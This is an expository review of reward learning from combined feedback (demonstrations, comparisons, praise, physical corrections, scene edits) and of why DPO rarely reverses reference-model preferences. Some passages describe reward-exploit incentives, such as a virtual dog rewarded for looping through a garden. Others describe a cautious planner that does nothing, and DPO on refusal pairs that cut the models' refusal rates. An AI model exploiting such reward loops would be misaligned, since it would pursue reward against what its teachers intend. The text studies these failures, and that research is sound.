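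The researchers tested what happens when these assumptions are wrong, for example when the simulated teacher is noisier than assumed. In two small grid worlds, the method kept at least 90% of its normal performance when the wrong assumption was about comparisons, ratings or stops. Wrong assumptions about demonstrations reduced performance to 38% of normal in one world and 50% in the other, about as low as when the assumptions about all four channels were wrong.

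The single demonstration had this influence despite the 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops, probably because the model treats each step as a separate choice, so one demonstration contributes many factors to the product. The estimates come from ten runs and are imprecise, but the drop is much too large to be sampling error. The number of signals in each channel is therefore a poor predictor of which channel will dominate.

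### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that a learner whose sources conflict should become less certain. Their example is Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. She may be trying to impress her friends, or she may be giving in to temptation despite wanting to eat healthily. A learner that relies on her words and one that relies on her actions will both be confident, and at least one will be wrong.

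Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method takes two reward functions, each inferred from one source, and produces a distribution over the reward functions that the learner should still consider. Each reward function is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of a situation such as the price of a flight. The researchers set out four properties that the distribution should have.

The learner may have got some weights wrong and others right, so the distribution should include every mixture that takes each weight from one source or the other. It should also include intermediate trade-offs. For example, Alice's assistant might have to choose among flights that take 9 hours for $1, 5 hours for $2, 2 hours for $6 and 1 hour for $9. She has asked for the shortest flight but usually buys cheap ones, and she might well prefer one of the two in the middle.

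The other two desiderata concern behaviour. Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, the distribution should too, so that the learner doesn't waste time on undisputed questions. Where they lead to different behaviours, the distribution should lead to each about equally often. Otherwise, the source with the larger numbers could dominate merely because of its scale.

The method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), works like this:

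1. Draw a random number *b* between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of behaviour records. Each comes from an agent pursuing the first reward function with probability *b*, and otherwise from an agent pursuing the second.
3. Find the single reward function that best explains the whole set, as if one person had produced it.
4. Repeat with new values of *b*, and keep all the resulting reward functions.

Because MIRD mixes behaviour instead of averaging weights, every reward function in the result leads, on average, to a blend of what the two original agents would do. Pursuing any of them is therefore at least as good, under the true reward function, as pursuing the worse of the two originals. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove, or at least claim, that no method of combining rewards can guarantee more, but this guarantee is of little use if one of the originals is terrible.

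MIRD meets the two desiderata about behaviour but not the two about weights. A variant, MIRD-IF, simulates agents for every mixture of the two sets of weights. It meets both desiderata about weights and keeps the balance between behaviours, but it guarantees agreement only when all the mixtures lead to the same behaviour.

The researchers compared these methods with simpler ones in a toy kitchen, where an agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. The agent can't undo any of this, and the planning method discourages it from steps that would stop it from pursuing a reward function that might still be right.

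In one test, the first source gave cake a reward of 3, the second gave toast a reward of 3, and both gave pasta a reward of 1. When the two reward functions were added, the agent made cake or toast. With MIRD, it made dough and stopped, which kept cake and toast possible but ruled out pasta. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour unused, because both high rewards might be errors and pasta might be what the person wanted. Making dough is sensible progress if one trusts the sources where they agree, but leaving the flour makes more sense if one suspects that both are partly wrong, because it keeps pasta possible.

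In another test, toast had a reward of 1 and the reward for cake varied from 0.01 to 0.7. Simply adding the rewards always produced toast. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, the larger reward was least likely to overwhelm the smaller one, but the agent sometimes did nothing, even though making dough would have served both goals. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trace this to the third step of the method, which sometimes infers that dough is bad when the simulated agents were just not pursuing cake.

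Caution can lead a planner to do nothing, and it also favors some norms over others. If a short delay does a customer little harm and a promise is hard to take back, a planner that protects its options will tend to check the order first, even when the evidence for the two norms is evenly balanced. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each reward function in the distribution requires a separate round of inference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested it only in a small world whose rules the agent knew.

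### When a second source reduces ambiguity

Sources that don't conflict may still leave the learner unsure, because several reward functions can fit the same data perfectly. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that combining two sources always leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone if the sources are incomparable, meaning that each can distinguish some pair of reward functions that the other can't.

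Suppose the raters saw only large orders and the transcripts cover only small ones. Only the ratings can distinguish "check large orders" from "never check", and only the transcripts can distinguish "check large orders" from "check every order", so it takes both sources to tell all three norms apart.

The theorem's usefulness is limited. Skalse and colleagues note that most kinds of feedback seem to leave similar ambiguities when they come from the same environment, so adding a different kind of feedback may help less than collecting feedback in a different environment. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a correct model of how each teacher produces it. Under those assumptions, two sources that reflect the same reward function can't conflict, because that function fits both. If a conflict persists however much data the learner collects, either a model of a teacher is wrong or the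 sources reflect different goals. There may then be no reward function that fits both sources, and the theorem doesn't show how to choose between them.

### Choosing what to ask for next

A learner that can ask for more feedback may be able to use it to resolve a conflict in the evidence it already has. Jeon and colleagues suggest asking for whatever kind of feedback is expected to reduce uncertainty most. In their simulations, the learner asked for demonstrations at first, when it knew little, and comparisons later, to refine what it had learned. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes the more pessimistic rule of choosing the feedback that would be most useful if the answer were the least helpful one possible.

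Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, also found that the best type of feedback depends on how much is available. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations narrowed down the possible reward functions most. With unlimited data, comparisons were most informative, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. A demonstration rules out many alternatives at once, but it only compares the best behaviour with others from the same starting point, whereas comparisons can eventually rank any two behaviours. This analysis assumes a teacher who never makes mistakes. With the noisy teachers that Ghosal and colleagues studied, comparisons can be better even when feedback is scarce.

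There may be no kind of feedback that is best in general. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, and none was best in all of them.

The environment in which feedback is given also matters. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave open questions that feedback in another would settle. Their method first chooses a few environments that complement each other, then the feedback to collect in each. They tested it on two families of 50 small worlds, holding back 10 from each. The inferred reward functions led to perfect or nearly perfect behaviour in the held-back worlds, while spreading the same number of queries at random left more errors. For the company, a few examples about replacements and goodwill credits may teach the system more than another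 hundred about refunds.

The learner may also be able to choose whom to ask, and the most reliable teacher is not always the best choice. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, point out that a perfectly reliable teacher always picks the better of two options and so never reveals how much better it is. A teacher who sometimes confuses options of similar value reveals the size of the difference by how often they make mistakes. If every rater had preferred checking first, the company would have known which reply was better but couldn't have calculated the gap of log 3 that it got from a 75% majority.

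Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 teachers comparing restaurants. A learner that chose which teacher to query for each question did better than one that always queried the most reliable teacher. It tended to start with reliable teachers, whose answers showed which features were good or bad, and then move to less reliable ones, whose answers showed by how much. But the learner was given every teacher's reliability (λ) in advance, and all the teachers shared one reward function. If their reward functions had differed, the learner would have wrongly treated their disagreement as evidence of how much better one restaurant was than another.

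In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the learner works out which features earlier teaching left unclear and chooses comparisons to clarify them. Each question comes with an explanation of what to pay attention to. In simulations with few questions, choosing comparisons this way improved results by up to 30.8% over a standard method. In the refund example, the unclear feature is the size of the order, since the supervisor deleted promises only on large ones. The assistant could show the supervisor two replies to a request for a $10 refund, one that checks first and one that doesn't, and explain that it wants to know whether small orders need a check.

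## Robots taught by praise, physical correction and a programmed reward

A learner needs a model of its teacher to infer the teacher's reward function, and many robots have no such model. They change their behaviour by a fixed rule when a signal arrives, and that rule can resolve a conflict between signals before anyone has considered which is right. This is easiest to see in robots that are scored in two ways at once, by a person's praise or disapproval and by a reward that engineers programmed in advance.

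### Praise against a programmed reward

Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, simulated a robot that sorts objects on a table and another that finds its way through a maze. In the maze, the programmed reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −0.01 for every other step. A simulated teacher also gave each action +1 if it was the one the teacher would have chosen and −1 otherwise. The table of results gives the number of steps within which the robot learned to do the task efficiently in 99% of successful training sessions.

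| Task | Praise alone | Programmed reward alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 503 | 2,476 | 503 |
| Maze | 393 | about 25,000 | 393 |

Once the robot had praise, the programmed reward made no visible difference. (On its own it did even worse at sorting than the table suggests. In 716 of 1,000 sessions the robot never got down to the required four steps per object, although it came within one.)

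The main reason is timing. The robot keeps an estimate *V* of how much reward lies ahead of each position, and a preference *p* for each action it could take there. The two signals change the preference for the latest action as follows:

$$\Delta p = \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,] \;\;\text{(programmed reward)} \qquad\quad \Delta p = \alpha f \;\;\text{(praise)}$$

Here *r* is the programmed reward for the step, *s* and *s′* are the positions before and after it, and *f* is the teacher's +1 or −1. The learning rate α was 0.1, and the factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, was 0.9.

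At the start, *V* is zero everywhere. A correct first step in the maze gains 0.1 from praise and loses 0.001 from the programmed reward, which is not yet any different for good and bad steps. When the robot first reaches the goal, only the last step gets credit, and *V* for the square before the goal rises to about 0.1. The next time the robot enters that square, the step that led there gains about 0.008. Credit moves back one square at a time and shrinks with each step, and the goal can be 24 steps away.

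The programmed reward also has less influence over time. As *V* becomes accurate, the expression in brackets approaches zero, while praise stays the same size. Najar and colleagues note that after a certain point, the reward function can no longer override the teacher's corrections.

Praise and reward hardly conflicted in these experiments, because the teacher's preferred route was also one of the best under the programmed reward. The results in the table therefore show only how quickly the robot learned. The closest thing to a conflict involved gestures, such as pointing left, whose meaning the robot had to learn by seeing which actions turned out well. Two directions in the maze were sometimes equally good, so the robot could earn the reward by going one way while the teacher pointed the other, and it then attached the wrong meaning to the gesture. With gestures in half the positions and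 only the programmed reward to learn from, the robot needed about 67,000 steps, far more than with no gestures. Adding praise reduced this to 113. The update rule suggests that the robot would also follow praise over the programmed reward in a sharper conflict, but the researchers didn't test one.

The teacher's advantage depended on responding to nearly every possible combination of position and action. When the teacher responded to only 90% of them, the maze took 605 steps. At 70% it took 9,904, because the robot had to fall back on the programmed reward for the rest. The robot could learn from praise that was wrong less than half the time, but adding a correct programmed reward brought no significant improvement. So praise had its influence because it was immediate and constant, and a careless teacher would have had much the same influence.

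The programmed reward had more influence in earlier work, where the person taught first and then stopped. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) first trained an agent with TAMER, a framework in which a person shapes an agent's behaviour through approval and disapproval, and then let it learn from a programmed reward. The combination performed better than either signal alone, both at the end of learning and over its whole course.

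In *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Knox and Stone (2011) then let the trainer step in at any time and added a technique that sets how strongly the trainer's approval influences the agent at each moment and in each situation. Such a technique lets engineers choose how far praise overrides the programmed reward instead of leaving it to timing. Knox and Stone also compared several ways of combining approval with the programmed reward, and reported that using approval to steer the agent's choice of action worked better than using it to alter the reinforcement learning update.

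### Praise as a message

A robot that uses praise only to guide its actions never adds the praise up. This is an advantage because the amounts of praise people give don't add up to a meaningful total.

Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to reach a house by following a path and staying out of the garden. People could respond to each step with anything from a mild shock to a few treats, which the researchers coded from −1 to +1. The researchers added up each person's responses along a loop in which a dog follows the path for three steps and returns to its starting point through the garden. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

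This is a problem because a dog that maximizes its total reward may keep returning to the garden, even though it is scolded on every visit. In an example with figures invented to match the average, each step along the path gives +0.7, each of two steps in the garden gives −0.7, and stepping back onto the path gives +0.5. The loop then adds 2.1 − 1.4 + 0.5 = 1.2. If the house is four steps away, a dog that walks straight there collects 2.8, one that does the loop once first collects 4.0, and one that does it ten times first collects 14.8.

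Discounting delayed rewards heavily enough can remove the incentive to do the loop first. If each step of delay takes 20% off the value of a reward, walking straight to the house is worth 2.07 and doing the loop first is worth 1.77. At 10%, doing the loop first is worth more, at 2.50 compared with 2.41.

Only one of the 39 participants gave feedback suited to a learner that maximizes its total reward. Seventeen more or less praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, so it could have earned praise by pacing up and down. Yet 92% of participants said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so most of them thought dogs could weigh praise against scolding.

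In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. They gave less praise as the dog improved, and the loop's total fell to +0.67, but the total was still positive for 24 of them. The researchers scripted the dogs' movements in both experiments, so no learner exploited the loop. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) confirmed the pattern in three sets of experiments, reported in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. They found that people strongly tend to use rewards and punishments to signal what the learner should do.

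Machines that treat feedback as a reward in itself have trouble. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, cite earlier work in which agents trained by people often unlearned what they had been taught, or picked up unintended behaviour that the trainers didn't notice. They argue that feedback works best as information about the value of an action. How a learner interprets feedback also affects whether the lesson lasts. A student who writes clearly only to earn a mentor's praise has no reason to continue once the mentor stops reading, but one who took the praise as a sign of what good writing is still has a reason to write clearly.

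The robots in Najar and colleagues' experiments avoid the loop, because praise changes the robot's preference for an action and never enters *V*. A scolded step becomes less likely however much praise follows it. But the robot can't use praise to plan ahead, and must wait for a judgement on each action.

### Learning from a push

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022), a person can guide a robot arm through a whole task, push it during part of a movement, or rank several of its attempts. The robot turns all three kinds of input into comparisons.

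A ranking is already a set of comparisons. For a demonstration, the robot generates smooth distortions of the person's path and treats the original as better than each of them. For a correction, it treats the corrected stretch as better than both what the robot was doing and distortions of the correction. It then trains a neural network to give the better path in each pair a higher score, using the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model. Earlier methods based on reward-rational choice needed a list of features that might matter, such as height above the table, but this one does not. Three networks learn from the same data, and the robot can ask about pairs of paths on which their scores disagree.

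The more comparisons the robot draws from one kind of feedback, the more weight that kind gets. Mehta and Losey weighted the three kinds equally. If a demonstration and a correction conflicted, generating more distortions of one could decide which prevailed, much as the assumed λ does in reward inference.

In their user study, 15 people taught a robot arm with seven joints. Five taught it to carry a cup close to the table, five to keep its distance from the person, and five to scoop and pour. Each person used four methods and gave six inputs with each. The new method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. Behaviour cloning, which copies the person's actions, received six demonstrations, as did adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations. A method developed for Atari games received two demonstrations and four preferences.

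The researchers measured regret, how far the learned movement fell short of the best one. On the distance task, the new method had lower regret than all three others. On the other two tasks, it clearly beat AIRL and the Atari method but not behaviour cloning. People rated it the best learner of the four. They also preferred it to AIRL and the Atari method, though perhaps partly because it took about 10 minutes to train and those two took over 15.

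Each method in the study used its own mix of feedback, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the mix. Simulations provide better evidence that the mix itself helped. When simulated people gave six inputs, the new method did better with all three kinds of feedback than with any one or two of them. Corrections were particularly useful because the robot updated its behaviour after each one, so the next correction addressed a remaining mistake.

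Starting without a list of features can also hurt performance. In simulations with one demonstration and 19 corrections, methods given all the relevant features matched the new method on some tasks and beat it on others, such as keeping a cup upright. They did worse when features were missing. A robot given only distance to the goal as a feature interpreted every push as feedback about that distance, even when the person was trying to protect a laptop.

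### Three readings of one intervention

Suppose a robot is about to carry a cup of coffee over a laptop, and a person grabs its arm and steers it around the laptop. The robot could copy what the person did, as in DAgger. In this method, the robot acts, an expert supplies the right action for the situations it gets into, and the robot trains on all the examples collected so far. This helps keep small errors from compounding the way they do in ordinary imitation, but it assumes the expert is close to optimal.

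*RLIF* (2023) uses a person's decision to intervene as the reward signal, so the robot learns to behave in ways that don't make people step in. What the person does after taking over need not be a good example. In the paper's experiments, this method strongly outperformed methods like DAgger, especially when the experts were poor.

A third option is to compare the person's movement with the one it replaced, as Mehta and Losey do.

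A small calculation shows how the three differ. Suppose the robot goes over the laptop in half its attempts and around it in the other half. The person takes control in 90% of the attempts that go over the laptop and, out of nervousness, in 10% of those that go around it. The person steers poorly, so the robot goes around the laptop in only some of the attempts where the person takes control.

| How often the person steers around the laptop | 70% | 20% | 5% |
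|---|---|---|---|
| Copying: how often the robot goes around | 70% | 20% | 5% |
| Comparison: share of informative comparisons that favour going around | 95% | 69% | 32% |
| Intervention as a penalty of 1: average penalty for going over / around | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 |

A comparison is informative here only if the person did something different from the robot. A robot that copies the person also copies all of their clumsiness. Comparison is much less affected, because the person mostly steps in when the robot is going wrong, and it starts to mislead only when fewer than one takeover in ten goes around the laptop. The penalty doesn't depend on how the person steers, so only the reading behind *RLIF* still works when the teacher steers badly, provided the teacher can recognize trouble. If the person stepped in on good attempts more often than on bad ones, the robot would learn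 to go over the laptop.

Comparison is less reliable than it looks in the table because real movements have more than two outcomes. For example, a person may steer the arm around the laptop but spill the coffee. Mehta and Losey's method also assumes that a correction is better than slightly distorted versions of it, but some distorted versions of a shaky correction will be better than the original. Learning from penalties, however, takes trial and error, which Mehta and Losey avoid because it can be slow, or unsafe with a person standing next to the arm.

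### When the correction and the reward are both flawed

A programmed reward and a teacher can compensate for each other's flaws. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this on Atari games and a simulated highway in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*. A proxy reward only roughly expresses what the designer wants. In the Atari games, it registered whether the player had gained or lost points but not how many. The teacher looked at short stretches of play and named a better action at one moment in each, labelling at most 1% of all moves.

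ICoPro first trains the agent to value each corrected action above the alternatives by a fixed margin. It then trains on the proxy reward while continuing to enforce the margin. To reduce the number of labels needed, it also treats the agent's own current choices in situations the teacher hasn't commented on as corrections. The corrections strongly influence the few moves they cover, and the reward helps to spread that influence to the rest.

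The teachers in the main experiments were trained agents of limited skill. These are average scores with the larger of two labelling budgets:

| Game | Teacher | Proxy reward alone (Rainbow) | Corrections alone (HG-DAgger) | Both (ICoPro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 25 | 62 |
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,540 | 1,774 | 3,052 | 3,188 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 13,259 | 23,344 |

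Corrections helped more than the reward in Boxing and Ms. Pac-Man, and less in Hero. In Seaquest the agent's average score exceeded its teacher's, though the teacher's scores varied enough that this may be chance. How the signals are combined also matters. When the researchers added the proxy reward to PVP, another method that learns from interventions, its score in Ms. Pac-Man fell from 1,686 to 920.

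Jiang and colleagues also replaced some of the corrections with random actions. ICoPro still performed well when a quarter of the corrections were random. With half of them random, it could play much better than its teacher.

A small trial with people used 500 corrections per task. On the highway, the proxy reward only penalized crashes. With the corrections added, the car learned to overtake at high speed, which it had never done with the reward alone, and crashed in 22% of episodes. An agent that only copied the same corrections was slower and crashed in 41%. In Pong, the agent that used both the reward and the corrections scored 7.83, and the one that only copied corrections scored −11.26.

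Metz and colleagues compared six types of feedback, found that none was best in every environment, and also tried averaging them. The types were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a group of similar situations) and preferences between such descriptions. Six of the ten environments had simulated bodies learning to move, one had a robot arm and three were driving tasks. The researchers fitted a separate reward model to each type of feedback, usually from 10,000 short clips of behaviour, and then trained agents on these models.

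Averaging all six reward models matched the best single model for a running robot called HalfCheetah. For a two-legged walker, averaging did no better than the average single model, and sometimes did worse. Weighting each model by its confidence didn't remove the problem.

The two description-based types of feedback generally did best, but demonstrations did best in the swimming task. As noise increased, reward models fitted to ratings and comparisons moved away from the true reward, while those fitted to descriptions were more stable. Moderate noise in corrections sometimes improved behaviour, perhaps because it kept the model from giving too much weight to tiny differences.

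Reward models fitted to demonstrations and corrections resembled the true reward least. Yet in a humanoid control task, agents trained on poorly matching reward models, particularly the one fitted to demonstrations, came close to expert performance. This result is evidence against judging a channel by how accurately it conveys the teacher's goal.

The researchers simulated all the feedback in this comparison, and the simulated corrections were unusually good. For each one, an expert agent took over from the same starting point, and the researchers kept only attempts that improved on the original. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about corrections from people who push a robot in roughly the right direction.

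### Working out what a correction was about

Even a skilful push can be ambiguous. Pushing a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture, so the robot may fit the correction perfectly but learn the wrong norm.

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) have the person correct the scene instead of pushing the robot. The person moves objects in a virtual scene until the robot's original movement is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the laptop must be the reason for the edit. Scene edits can also express norms that pushes cannot, such as keeping a cup away from the laptop wherever the robot is.

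The researchers tested this with a cup next to a laptop, where the robot had to avoid only the laptop. Corrections to the robot's movement didn't teach any of their models which object to avoid, and all the models penalized the area around both. When trained on scene edits, a model that represents each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned roughly the right area. Two models that represent the whole scene as a network of objects avoided too wide an area. FERL, an earlier method for learning new features from people, couldn't link the edits to the laptop at all.

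The network models were better at a conditional norm, which was to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not when carrying a closed one. They learned almost perfectly that a closed cup required no detour. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so they did not test whether other people would find editing a scene natural, or would know when to edit it and when to push the robot.

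Demonstrations have a similar ambiguity. If someone carries a cup past a laptop at a different distance each time, the distance may not matter to them, or they may have been busy keeping the cup level. The robot in Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that vary more than they should if the person had been paying attention to them. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure how to handle, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When it combines the old and new demonstrations, it assumes a low reliability λ for that feature in the old ones and a high λ in the new ones. It therefore assigns reliability separately to each feature in each set of demonstrations, whereas most methods assign one value to the whole channel.

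Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. All of them knew the four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, avoid the laptop and avoid people. They gave new demonstrations after hearing the explanation, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned so far, or with no guidance. On a scale where the full range of possible behaviour is 1, demonstrations given after the explanation improved the learned reward function by 0.021. Those given after watching the robot made it worse by 0.016, and unguided ones made it worse by 0.018.

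The differences are small but statistically significant. They overstate the effect of the explanation alone, because that was the only condition in which the robot adjusted λ for the feature it had named. The researchers also made sure that the explanation always named the right feature, whereas a robot relying on its own guesses would sometimes name the wrong one.

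## Why DPO rarely reverses what the reference model already prefers

In the robot experiments, the programmed reward lost influence as the robot's estimates caught up with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference pairs, has a similar weakness. Each pair affects the model less as the model improves on its starting point, even if it still gives the worse response more probability. In theory, raters' preferences can outweigh the demonstrations that shaped the starting model, but in experiments published in 2024, training usually ended before that happened and sometimes made both responses in a pair less likely.

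### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective introduced earlier can be written as follows, with *x* left out because it stays the same throughout:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\,r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

To find the best policy, Rafailov and colleagues define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

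Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective then becomes β log *Z* − β KL(π‖π\*). Training can't change *Z*, and the divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* maximizes the objective.

Nobody can compute *Z*, because it sums over every possible response. But one can turn the definition around and express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

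The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so *Z* cancels. DPO then puts the model in training, π_θ, in the place of π\* and makes the raters' choices as probable as possible. For a preferred response *y*_w and a rejected response *y*_l, let *o*_θ be the probability of *y*_w divided by that of *y*_l under the model in training, and let *o*_ref be the same ratio under the reference model. The loss is

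$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\log\frac{o_\theta}{o_{\text{ref}}}$$

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a probability. The quantity *m* is the margin. It measures how much more the model favours the preferred response than the reference model did. Every pair therefore starts with a margin of zero and a loss of log 2, or 0.693, whichever response the reference model favours.

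### The ideal result for one pair

Suppose a share α of raters prefer *y*_w. The average loss over all the raters is lowest when the model predicts that share exactly, which gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves that this holds for both RLHF and DPO. With α = 0.75, it gives the refund results calculated earlier. At β = 1, the odds of checking first rise from 0.25 to 0.75, or 43% of replies, so most replies still follow the demonstrations. At β = 0.5, the odds rise to 2.25, or 69% of replies, so most follow the raters' preference.

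The formula requires the true share of raters who prefer one response to the other, which most datasets don't record. They usually contain one rater's choice for each pair, or only the majority's. If the loss treats that choice as unanimous, α is 1 and the ideal odds are infinite. Training can never reach infinite odds, so the result depends on when it stops.

The formula also assumes that the model can adjust the odds of each pair separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses worth 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If the data contain many comparisons of the first response with the third, training makes the first more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely.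 In the paper's test, DPO ranked the best response last and lowered the average reward. This didn't happen when raters compared every pair equally often, so how often each pair is compared can affect the outcome even when every label is correct.

### Why training stops before the ranking flips

A model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Let *c* be the reference model's log-ratio for the wrong answer, log[π_ref(*y*_l)/π_ref(*y*_w)]. To rank the pair correctly, the model has to make up this whole gap, which raises the margin from zero to β*c*. Chen and colleagues therefore prove that the model ranks the pair correctly only once its loss has fallen to −log σ(β*c*). With β = 0.1, this gives:

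| *c* | How many times more probable the reference model makes the wrong answer | Loss at which the ranking flips | Weight of the pair at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (refund example) | 4 | 0.626 | 0.47 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 50 | about 5 × 10²¹ | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

The weight determines how strongly a pair changes the model. It equals σ(−margin), and *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) explains that it is therefore 1/2 for every pair at the start and falls as the margin grows. When *c* is 50, the weight is close to zero by the time the two responses are equally likely. If every step moved the odds in proportion to the weight and nothing else affected them, closing a gap of 50 would take about 56 times as many steps as closing a gap of 10.

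A gap of 50 is less extreme than it sounds, because token probabilities multiply. If the preferred reply is 50 tokens longer and each extra token has a probability of 37%, the extra length alone creates that gap. Chen and colleagues note that preferred responses are usually longer, and found that the hardest pairs to learn were much longer than the easy ones.

The fading weight helps keep the model from degenerating, which could happen when Rafailov and colleagues tried a simple version of DPO without it. But the weight shrinks as the model improves on the reference model, even if it still prefers the wrong answer. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. In their example, β is 1 and the reference model favours the wrong answer by a log-ratio of 3, or 20 to 1. Training reduces the log-ratio to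 1, or 2.7 to 1. The model still favours the wrong answer, but the weight has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.12.

Chen and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preference pairs, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. When validation loss was lowest, where engineers normally stop training, the model had corrected under 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen steadily, mostly because the model's preference grew stronger on pairs it already ranked correctly. They repeated the experiment with GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, but only on this dataset, and all three models are small and old by current standards.

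They also tested open models that others had tuned with DPO or RLHF. On most datasets, these models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Comparing models before and after preference training is more informative. On Anthropic's test pairs, with probabilities adjusted for length, the chat model Zephyr went from 49.5% before DPO to 50.9% after it, and Tulu 2 went from 51.8% to 51.4%. On one synthetic dataset, Zephyr went from 94% to 95%. Some of these models may never have trained on the preferences in the test, which would help explain the low scores. That explanation doesn't apply to the Pythia experiment, which tested the model on its own training pairs.

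Chen and colleagues also used a dataset with several raters per pair, which let them calculate from the odds formula how often a perfectly trained model would rank responses as the raters did. For Zephyr, the median over the range of β they tried was 98% of pairs, but the actual model matched the raters on only 54%.

Engineers can easily miss this because reward accuracy, a common measure of progress in DPO, counts a pair as correct whenever its margin is positive. If the assistant's odds of checking first rise from 1:4 to 1:2, the pair counts as correct even though the assistant still usually promises first.

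### When the preferred response also becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. An assistant that checks first in 60% of replies and promises first in 30% has the same loss as one that checks first in 0.6% and promises first in 0.3%. The second assistant does something else in about 99% of replies, and what it does in those replies doesn't affect the loss.

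In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the term likelihood displacement for a drop in the probability of preferred responses while the loss improves. Other researchers had already seen this and attributed it to causes such as limited model capacity or the interaction of many training examples. Razin and colleagues showed that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained models to prefer "No" to "Never" when replying to a statement. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten prompts, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44.

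A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, scores each token by how well the token's own list matches it, and gives higher-scoring tokens more probability. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its representation in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Suppose, with invented figures, that the first number measures agreement and the second measures emphasis, and that "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" is (1, 0). Then "No" minus "Never" is (0.5, −1), and adding this to the representation changes the score of "Never" by −1.75, of "No" by −0.5 and of "Yes" by +0.5. The model now prefers "No" to "Never" by a wider margin, but "Yes" has gained on both, because "Never" is a stronger form of "No" and moving away from it also means moving towards agreement.

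The same thing happened with whole responses in a test of safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO solely to make models refuse unsafe requests, which the models already did most of the time. They had each model write two answers per request and labelled refusals as better. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the requests in the training set, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%.

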